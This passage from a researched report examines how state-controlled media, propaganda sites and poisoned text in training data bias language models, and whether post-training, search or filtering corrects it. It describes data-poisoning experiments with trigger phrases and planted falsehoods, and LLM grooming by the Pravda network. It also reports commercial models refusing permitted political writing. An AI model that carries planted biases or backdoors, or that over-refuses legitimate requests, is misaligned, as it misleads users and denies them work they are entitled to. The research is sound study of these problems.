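Waight and colleagues tested the effect on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from the same state-controlled newspapers, or general web pages from CulturaX with the matching documents removed. They matched the unscripted articles to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. Every version then received the same short post-training, mostly in English.

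The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, this would happen 50 percent of the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it happened almost 80 percent of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the examples totalled no more than 3.3 million tokens, about as many as Slocum and colleagues needed to implant one false fact.

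All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. These are the answers to two of the questions after 64,000 examples, in paraphrase:

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system with free voting |
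| Unscripted news | No, it is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct severely |

Single answers don't always follow the averages. On elections, for example, the model trained on general web pages gave a more favourable answer than the one trained on unscripted news. The 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. A separate test that rated each answer individually gave similar results, as did a repeat with the newer Llama 3.1.

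The experiment exaggerates what the same text would do in a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the scripted news came last, when training text tends to have the most influence. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The experiment also tests only half of media control, because the researchers added official text but never removed critical text.

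### The same question in Chinese and English

Llama's answers changed most when the questions were in Chinese. They also changed in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than Japanese does. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

The researchers first tested this on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked it the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, although that average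 combines questions with strong results in opposite directions.

For a larger comparison, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Several of the models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear tendency to do so for the United States or Britain.

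People ask chatbots about Chinese politics. The researchers estimate that it is the subject of 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When they repeated the test with 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites and 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, the gap between languages remained.

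Nearly half of the political prompts in the WildChat sample asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work. A Chinese student who asks for an essay on national rejuvenation probably needs official phrasing to get a good mark. Some of the gap may therefore arise because models correctly predict what the user wants. A model must have learned that style from text that uses it, but it can write in the style on request without holding the views expressed.

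### Press freedom in 37 other countries

If media control is the cause, the same pattern should appear in other countries. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so that one government has most of the influence over what people publish in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in the national language and in English, using 4,941 prompts in all. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

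Answers in the local language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. In the freest countries, answers in English were about as favourable as those in the local language, or more so. This is evidence against patriotism as the explanation, since patriotism should also make Norwegian text favour Norway.

The researchers also asked about the United States in the same languages. Press freedom generally no longer predicted the difference, so answers in the languages of less free countries are not simply more favourable to every government. When the questions were about China, answers in those languages were somewhat more favourable.

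Only six of the 37 countries are in the lowest category of press freedom: India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. India fits the comparison poorly because much of its press publishes in English. Countries with little press freedom also differ from Norway in wealth and in how much text their people put online. The comparison, which Waight and colleagues call correlational, can't separate these factors from censorship.

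### Repeating the tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then the models it had tested were nearly obsolete, so the researchers reran the main tests on models that were current in spring 2026. According to Good Authority, the findings held. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, was tested on 38 countries (the original 37 and China), and its answers still favoured the government more where the press was less free.

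Some methods changed. In the original tests, each company's models had a judge from the same company, but *Model Audit*, on the study's companion site, describes a panel of six judges from five companies. The new country comparison also leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, as *Cross-National Audit* explains. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent of the questions, so refusals can't account for its results. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, so its results describe only the questions it answered in both languages.

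*Memorization Evidence*, also on the site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of that increase may come from the new procedure. For old and new models alike, the scoring software now looks for the expected ending anywhere in the output instead of only at the start. But the new models could write up to 256 tokens, while the old ones could write only 64, and only the new models were told to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with general phrases within one model is more reliable.

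### Post-training, language and Chinese law

A gap between languages could also come from post-training. If most of a company's example answers and feedback are in English, they would move the model's English answers away from what it learned in pretraining and affect its Chinese answers less. State-coordinated text would then still be the source of the Chinese answers, and post-training would explain why the English ones differ. But if Chinese-speaking graders rewarded cautious or official phrasing, the gap could arise without any such text in the corpus. Outsiders can't rule this out for GPT or Claude.

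Post-training may also teach a model to apply a country's speech laws. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, asked ten commercial models for material criticising the authorities in ten countries. Five of the countries enforce laws against such criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests about those five and 14 percent of requests about the other five, even though the Board sent every request from Australia.

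Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Osmonbekov also found that Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests for flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and that laws against insulting the monarch usually appeared in its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for political material. The two Gemini models are of the same generation and probably share much of their training text, which suggests that the difference between them comes from later training or settings.

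The Board's study does not establish the cause. Nicolas Suzor, one of its advocates, stresses this in a post summarised by DCN, a network of digital rights researchers. Refusing to write a flyer also differs from describing China as a democracy. A model can learn from accurate news reports that Thailand punishes insults to its king.

Another possible cause is that people write more warmly about China in Chinese than in English, even without censorship. The Llama experiment partly supports this, because general Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar topics in the same language, which a difference between languages can't explain. General Chinese web pages also aren't a neutral baseline, because they are subject to censorship too.

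Rules for Chinese developers can't directly explain how American models behave, but they matter for DeepSeek. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China on 99 percent of the prompts, in both Chinese and English. Such a large gap in English suggests a cause beyond the Chinese-language training data.

### Separating the data from the developer's rules

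In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish bias in the data from guardrails, the rules developers add to keep a model from giving certain answers. In March 2025 they asked models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral to rate leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

The developer's nationality did not fully explain the ratings. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral overall, and Mistral's model did not rate Macron higher than the others did. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, but still below Macron. In English, it gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings of any country or region, which Chinese regulators are unlikely to have asked for. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model inherited views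 from Western text.

DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably when the questions were in Chinese, especially in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters and have had different media systems, so a difference between the scripts is better evidence of a media effect than a difference between Chinese and English. The comparison is still imperfect, because in Waight's experiment, training Llama on scripted news in simplified characters also made its answers in traditional characters more favourable.

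To look for guardrails, Chang and colleagues read the reasoning that DeepSeek writes before its answer. When they asked about Xi, the reasoning contained a description of the subject as "highly sensitive" and a statement that the model should avoid commenting on domestic policies. The answer contained a pledge of firm support for Xi's leadership. The researchers conclude that the reasoning exposes an explicit directive, but the model could equally have learned this caution from examples of cautious answers, without any written rule. Either way, the avoidance looks like a result of post-training, while the pledge reads like official Chinese prose, so post-training and official text can evidently both influence a single answer.

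The same study reports that models told to hold a higher opinion of a leader agreed more with flattering falsehoods, for example that Vladimir Putin rides bears. This shows that a model can answer in line with an assigned opinion, but not whether a favourable view learned from state media makes a model accept more false claims.

Media control through training data remains the best single explanation for the results as a whole, mainly because it predicts both the pattern across countries and the extra effect of scripted text. It is unknown how much of the gap in any commercial chatbot comes from state-coordinated text. Measuring that would require comparing the chatbot with an otherwise matched model pretrained without that text.

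### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments wrote any of this text to influence models. The case may be different for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish millions of articles. In its April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) judges that the network almost certainly aims to shape language models' answers. Researchers call publishing text for this purpose "LLM grooming".

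The audit found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to crawl because it has a file that tells crawlers where they may go and a sitemap that lists its pages. Many ordinary websites have the same files, so their presence doesn't prove intent.

A monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages. Even if one release contained all 40,000 articles, they would be only one page in 50,000. Their share of the pages on a particular claim about Ukraine probably matters more, and it could be far higher. DFRLab expects the problem to be worse in languages with less text. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence in languages that are scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country.

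To see whether propaganda had got further than the archive, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of known articles to the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. A base model suits this test because it has had no post-training that might make it refuse. But its training text ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so it can't show whether any model has learned from them. DFRLab tested older material instead:

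| Material | In Common Crawl | Completion by Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pravda network, English site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025 | Not testable, mostly too recent |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, through its site Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | None |
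| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, ordinary pages | Page shells without article text | None |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on a Glassbridge site | Readable text | Almost word for word |

An article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, repeated the false Kremlin story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Llama reproduced text from the article, which is strong evidence that it was trained on that text. The text may not have come from the page in Common Crawl, because other sites may have reprinted the article and Meta filters its data in its own way.

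The archive held far more pages from Doppelgänger's site than copies of the single RT article, yet the model reproduced none of the site's text that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have seen each page too rarely to memorise it.

Common Crawl saved Glassbridge's pages without their articles, because the pages load the articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run it. The press releases on the same sites were plain text, and Llama could complete one about a CGTN documentary on the Iraq War. It could also supply the phone number and web address of a PR firm linked to the network.

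### Reciting an article and believing it

The audit shows that Pravda text is in a public archive that many developers use, and that one older model memorised at least one piece of Russian state propaganda. It doesn't establish any of the four causal links for Pravda articles, because developers may filter them out before training. DFRLab goes further than this evidence when it writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future answers on Russian foreign policy.

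DFRLab didn't report asking Llama whether the laboratories story is true, so the model's copying of the RT article is weak evidence that it treats the story as true. To explain the danger, the audit cites the 250-document result, which concerned trigger phrases rather than whether a model treats a claim as true. According to DFRLab, few outlets outside Russia covered the story, which makes it more plausible that a model would treat it as true. Nobody has counted how many pages in the corpus repeat the story and how many refute it.

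Waight's Llama experiment comes closest to testing belief, because it measured the model's answers before and after training on state text. No equivalent for Pravda articles seems to exist. Researchers could run one now by continuing the pretraining of an open model on the archived articles, diluted with ordinary news, and comparing it with a matched control. Testing whether the articles have already affected models would require a large base model trained on text from 2025 or later. Researchers would need to ask it about the Pravda network's claims in several wordings and languages, and also prompt it to complete the network's articles.

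## Do later training and web search undo the damage?

The Llama model that reproduced RT's article was a base model, but most people use assistants that have gone through post-training and can search the web. If these later steps corrected the flaws in the pretraining text, those flaws would matter little to users.

Post-training can teach a model to reject a myth, admit uncertainty, refuse a request or drop a hostile tone, and chat models score well above base models of similar ability on TruthfulQA. But developers can't write an example answer for every falsehood in trillions of tokens, so post-training corrects the falsehoods they didn't think of only if the model generalises from the examples they wrote.

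### What post-training leaves in place

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning updates only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights. It also reports that groups of problematic words in the final layer of base models remained after preference training. This is weak evidence about how a model answers, since changing a few weights can be enough to change its reply.

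Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on its own set of example answers and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the models' behaviour, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers.

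Post-training still changed individual scores substantially. One score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how prior beliefs distort logical judgments. The usual post-training moved it from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. The two models also differ in architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that their biases come from the pretraining text alone.

The tools used to correct a model can be biased too. Preference training often uses a reward model, a program that scores answers, and developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Gemma favoured different kinds of words from those built on Llama. Training narrowed the gap but did not close it, whatever preference data the researchers used.

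Post-training can also strengthen a flaw. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined an internal signal that makes models follow cues such as an answer suggested by the user. The signal was three to five times stronger after post-training.

### False comparisons that survived

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether planted pretraining text still affects a finished chatbot. The researchers pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which they had planted, and then post-trained the models.

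Three kinds of planted text used a trigger phrase meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favour one side of 100 comparisons. Half of these compared products, and half were factual errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

After post-training, the models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One model said that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave Texas's area as 121,500 square miles, less than half the real figure. The gibberish and the repeated instructions also persisted.

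Compliance with harmful requests did not persist after post-training. The post-training data contained many examples of safe replies to such requests and presumably none about the size of Texas, so post-training may have removed only the behavior its examples addressed. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn the harmful pattern in the first place.

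The experiment used a lot of planted text. If the 100 comparisons shared it equally, each got about a million tokens. Each comparison had only 40 different questions, so the models must have seen each short dialogue hundreds of times. The planted text also imitated chatbot conversations, which ordinary web pages rarely do, and the training run was only 5 percent of the usual length. The researchers tested smaller amounts only for text that made the models produce gibberish, and that effect survived when the planted text was 0.001 percent of the training data.

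A later experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested slanted data instead of false facts. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Two versions also included artificial documents, making up roughly 1 percent of the data, about AI systems that behave well in one version and badly in the other. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

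| Added documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 34% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 9% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | Below the model with no added documents |

The good examples still had a large effect after post-training, but the bad ones had lost theirs. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad documents only towards the end of pretraining, the harm lasted. They trained each version once, and their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse, not with behaviour like avoiding shutdown.

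Waight and colleagues again found a gap between Chinese and English answers about China in the models of spring 2026. If the gap comes from the pretraining text, it is another example of an effect that survives later training. Standard tests might not reveal such effects. When Churina and colleagues trained models on false facts, scores on TruthfulQA and a similar benchmark did not change significantly in six of eight conditions, although the falsehoods carried over into other languages.

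### Does only full retraining remove a falsehood?

A company can keep a document on its servers without its model continuing to present the document's claims as fact. Some people nevertheless think a chatbot can never get rid of what it has absorbed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* says that a company keeps whatever its chatbot ingests forever, and that the information becomes training data whose sources vanish. The article is right that sources get lost in training.

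Correcting a false oven temperature only requires changing the model's answers and whatever depends on them. The idea that only full retraining works comes partly from privacy research. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that European law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and that the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without their data. That standard suits someone who wants every trace of a record removed.

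Retraining can also fail if developers find only some of the bad text. In *Potion* (2024), removing the known part of the data that planted a trigger and then retraining undid 40.68 percent of the poisoning, compared with 93.72 percent for a method that modifies the trained model and needs less computation. The experiments covered only triggers, but developers face the same difficulty with a myth paraphrased on thousands of pages.

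Editing stored facts directly takes much less computation. An editing method looks for the weights that link a subject to an answer and changes them so that, for example, "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. *Believe It or Not* tested one such method, AlphaEdit, by breaking each false story into single-sentence edits. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a story without its consequences, and they did poorly on related tasks and when challenged. The test was demanding, since these methods normally change isolated facts rather than whole stories.

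Further training on 40,000 artificial documents worked much better, even though the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. So a developer can change a model's belief thoroughly without full retraining. To stop the model from bringing up the new fact in unrelated answers, the researchers had to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each artificial document.

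These experiments replaced true beliefs with false ones. Correcting an error may be easier, because the truth fits better with everything else the model has learned. Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the most fragile. However, when Tian and Rizoiu corrected false capitals in a small model, it named the right cities again but still made poor decisions. Llama also never fully recovered from training on junk tweets.

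### State propaganda and current assistants

Assistants with web access can also correct a learned error by looking up the answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran in July with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. The test used 15 false stories spread since December 2025 by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

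They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also collected the AI summaries that three search engines show above their links. To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin with a correct reply, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion.

| Product | Questions that got an answer or summary | Result |
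| --- | --- | --- |
| Six chatbots, on average | 30 each | Debunked about three-quarters |
| Google AI Overview | 27 | Debunked most |
| DuckDuckGo summaries | Between Google and Bing | Between Google and Bing |
| Microsoft Bing summaries | Fewer than 15 | Failed to debunk most |

NPR also compared these products with ordinary search results, this time counting only complete failures. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was lenient towards search engines, because a reader might never open the one sound link that let a page pass. Chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries failed more often.

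Some chatbot answers were partly right. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that the story had no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft. That protects users who ask those exact questions, but it doesn't show that the model behind the summaries has changed.

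Results vary with the claims and models tested. Eleven chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026 (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In August, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time (Mediaweek, *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users*, 2026).

### Full Fact's questions about fresh claims

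Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published less encouraging results in the same month as NPR. Since February 2026, its reporters had been asking models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check on it, and again afterwards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5.

In five months, they recorded 39 major errors. The published list has 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared and six from after, and a single entry can cover several models. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate to compare with NPR's.

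The earlier entries also involve a different kind of claim. Of the 33, 27 concern pictures or videos, such as a fake image of a broken Ryanair window that three models called real. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. A model that can't open the post may have to guess whether the image is real.

Google said Full Fact had tested outdated Gemini models through a developer channel. It said that when it later tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them. But the fact checks were online by then, so the retest doesn't show what users would have seen earlier.

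Publication helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterward, and other corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. But five of the 33 errors persisted in at least one model. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

### Learned or looked up?

Neither test can show whether errors from pretraining survive, because most of the claims were probably too new to appear in the models' pretraining text. An assistant that rejects a claim may have found a fact check, learned in post-training to question false premises, or recognised a familiar kind of propaganda. If it accepts a claim, it may have trusted an unreliable web page or guessed.

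Answers with citations can still be unreliable. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, mentioned by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Companies' explanations can also be unhelpful. When a newspaper found that Mistral's assistant often repeated falsehoods about France and the Macrons, Mistral attributed the problem both to assistants connected to web search and to those that were not, Euronews (2025) reports.

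A false story about a petition against Taiwan's president shows how retrieval can help or harm. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported signature counts seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. In a separate NewsGuard audit, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot cited an article from a network of fake news sites.

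Search also leads assistants to answer questions they would once have refused. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained live web search, refusals in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31 percent to zero, and false answers rose from 18 to 35 percent, according to The Decoder. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent. Nearly half of the overall rise in false answers could therefore come from answering more questions.

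How well web search works depends on the quality of the available pages. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in answers that succeeded. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures, because some claims may have had few reliable pages about them. In a working paper, the political scientist Morgan Wack found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

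People can create that imbalance deliberately. According to Columbia Journalism Review, an advertising firm working for the Israeli government set up a website for a fake American think tank, and the site published more than half a million words in nine days. An assistant could cite a page from such a site as soon as a search engine lists it, long before any model has trained on it.

Researchers could separate learning from retrieval by asking the same model about falsehoods that were common before its training cutoff, with search on and then off. If the model repeated a myth only with search off, the error would still be in its weights and retrieval would be masking it. The myth could then return in any product that uses the model without search. If the model repeated it only with search on, the retrieved pages would be the likely cause, and retraining on cleaner text might not help.

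## Can false and biased text be filtered out before training?

Correcting a finished model is unreliable, so it would be better to keep false and biased text out of the training data. Developers already discard most of the web pages they could train on, mainly to save computation and raise test scores. Their filters check whether a page is readable, original and useful, but rarely whether it is true.

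### What each filter judges

Olmo 3 has one of the best-documented pipelines. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and reduced them in these steps:

| Step | What it judges | Documents left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site blocklist and simple rules | Whether the site is known for spam or pornography, and the text's length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
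| Exact duplicates | Whether the same text appears elsewhere | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Whether almost the same text appears elsewhere | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Whether long passages appear elsewhere | 9.7 billion |
| Quality classifier and mixing | Topic, and resemblance to helpful answers | 3.15 billion |

The blocklist filters pages only by address. Some developers use lists that also cover sites with false content. The training data for the German-first model in *From Data to Device* (2026) excludes sites on the UT1 list, which has a category for fake news. Schools commonly use this list to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. But a list of sites misses false articles on unlisted sites and removes accurate articles on listed ones.

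The simple rules delete pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols, repeat themselves or contain common spam phrases. A page can pass all of these rules and still make a false claim, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

Removing duplicates changes how often a false claim appears in the training data without anyone checking whether the claim is true. If 500 sites copy a false news report word for word, only one copy remains, but if 500 writers reword it, all 500 versions may remain. An institutional error may also survive if every textbook phrases it differently. Removing duplicates also reduces a widely reprinted correction to one copy.

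The quality classifier is a small program trained to tell two sets of text apart. Olmo's developers used chatbot conversations, example answers, and explanations from a Reddit forum as good examples, and ordinary web pages as bad ones. A page scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation, so a clear explanation of a myth also scores well. The classifier in *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish models, uses statistics about characters, words and sentences, which reveal even less about whether a text is true.

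*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection, shows how little developers agree about text quality. Reflection tested two widely used quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult pages that people had labelled good or bad. It measured the chance that each classifier would rank a good page above a bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52. Reflection then trained its own classifier on several hundred thousand pages labelled by a language model, and this classifier scored 0.91.

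However, Reflection mainly tested how much computation a model needs to reach a given loss on other text. On general web text, its classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as one of the two older ones. If the test pages repeat a myth, removing that myth from the training text makes the score worse.

Safety classifiers detect harmful text, which is not the same as false text. Olmo's web pipeline doesn't list one, but the pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes one for sensitive content. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores text with both a classifier trained on 10,000 expert-labelled examples and a language model, then uses the higher score. This catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text, and the paper calls over-censoring a major challenge.

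### A filter for propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an attempt to remove propaganda from training data. The developers blocked certain websites but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in their Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics.

The blocklist was predictably insufficient, since most of the copied Chinese state news that Waight's team found was also on ordinary websites. Deleting whole topics catches the copies on other sites, but it also deletes independent Russian journalists' reports on the war, which use much the same keywords as the propaganda. The filter therefore removes the slant but leaves the model without Russian coverage of the war, so the model has to answer questions about it in Russian using text in other languages.

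Blocking sites is still useful when the source is known. A developer could use web addresses to exclude the Pravda network articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, although this would not remove copies on other sites.

### Why a good filter still removes mostly good text

Suppose a developer had an accurate filter for false claims. Of a million documents, 1 percent contain a false claim. The filter catches 90 percent of these and wrongly removes 5 percent of the rest:

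| Documents | Removed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a false claim | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Without one | 49,500 | 940,500 |

The filter reduces the share of bad documents from 1 percent to 0.11 percent, but it discards 5.5 good documents for every bad one because good documents were 99 times as common.

If each of the remaining 1,000 documents repeats a different falsehood, the model may learn very few of them. If all 10,000 originally concerned one claim, the filter would leave 1,000 documents about it, which is below the range in which Slocum's models began to assert false facts (2,000 to 10,000 documents). But 1,000 is still four times the number of documents that installed a trigger phrase in Souly's experiments.

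These counts grow with the corpus. At the same rates, filtering Olmo's 9.7 billion documents would leave 9.7 million bad ones and remove about 480 million good ones. The bad documents that remain could easily include 10,000 copies of a popular myth.

The filter does better if what matters is the balance of true and false text on a subject. Suppose 40 documents repeat a myth and 60 correct it. If the filter makes mistakes equally often on every subject, about 4 documents that repeat the myth and 57 that correct it would remain. But corrections usually quote the claim they reject, so a crude filter may remove many of them too. Henderson's team had a similar reason for leaving their legal corpus almost unfiltered.

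### Whose writing the filters removed

Wrongful removals do more damage when they affect some groups of writers more than others. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a web corpus whose creators had deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Only about 31 percent of the deleted pages were mostly sexual. The filter removed 42 percent of the pages classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 percent of those classified as white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

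Quality classifiers have had similar problems. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. It did not give higher scores to news from reliable sources than to news from unreliable ones, so it is hard to defend as a way to select accurate writing.

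Some current pipelines have dropped word lists. *FLUX* (2026) compared four versions of its pipeline. Two included a bad-words filter, but the final one did not. Reflection found that standard rules about a page's form would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the text it had selected from web pages on mathematics, code and science, so it wrote separate rules for those subjects.

Developers have more reason to notice when a filter deletes mathematics than when it deletes dialects, because losing mathematics lowers the model's benchmark scores. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit by dialect or income for the classifiers behind Olmo 3 and Beam.

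### Keeping a whole subject out of a model

Filtering can work well when the aim is to remove a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of these terms. More than 90 percent of the corpus contained fewer and went straight into training. In one version of the pipeline, a classifier then checked flagged documents from the last stage of training. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

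The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same number of tokens for filtered and unfiltered text. On questions that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on other subjects did not visibly fall. Further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology restored the knowledge much less easily in these models than in models where it had only been suppressed after pretraining.

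These models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. So a model trained on perfectly filtered text could still repeat a false claim from a web page it finds while answering.

Removing false claims is also harder than removing a whole subject. A subject has its own vocabulary, while "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" use almost the same words. The strict filter would delete both. Deleting both is acceptable if a model should know nothing about the subject, but people will ask a chatbot about vaccines.

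O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the training data, hoping the models would learn wrong answers. This suppressed the knowledge no better than filtering did, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject without teaching a coherent false account of it.

### Does filtering for accuracy help?

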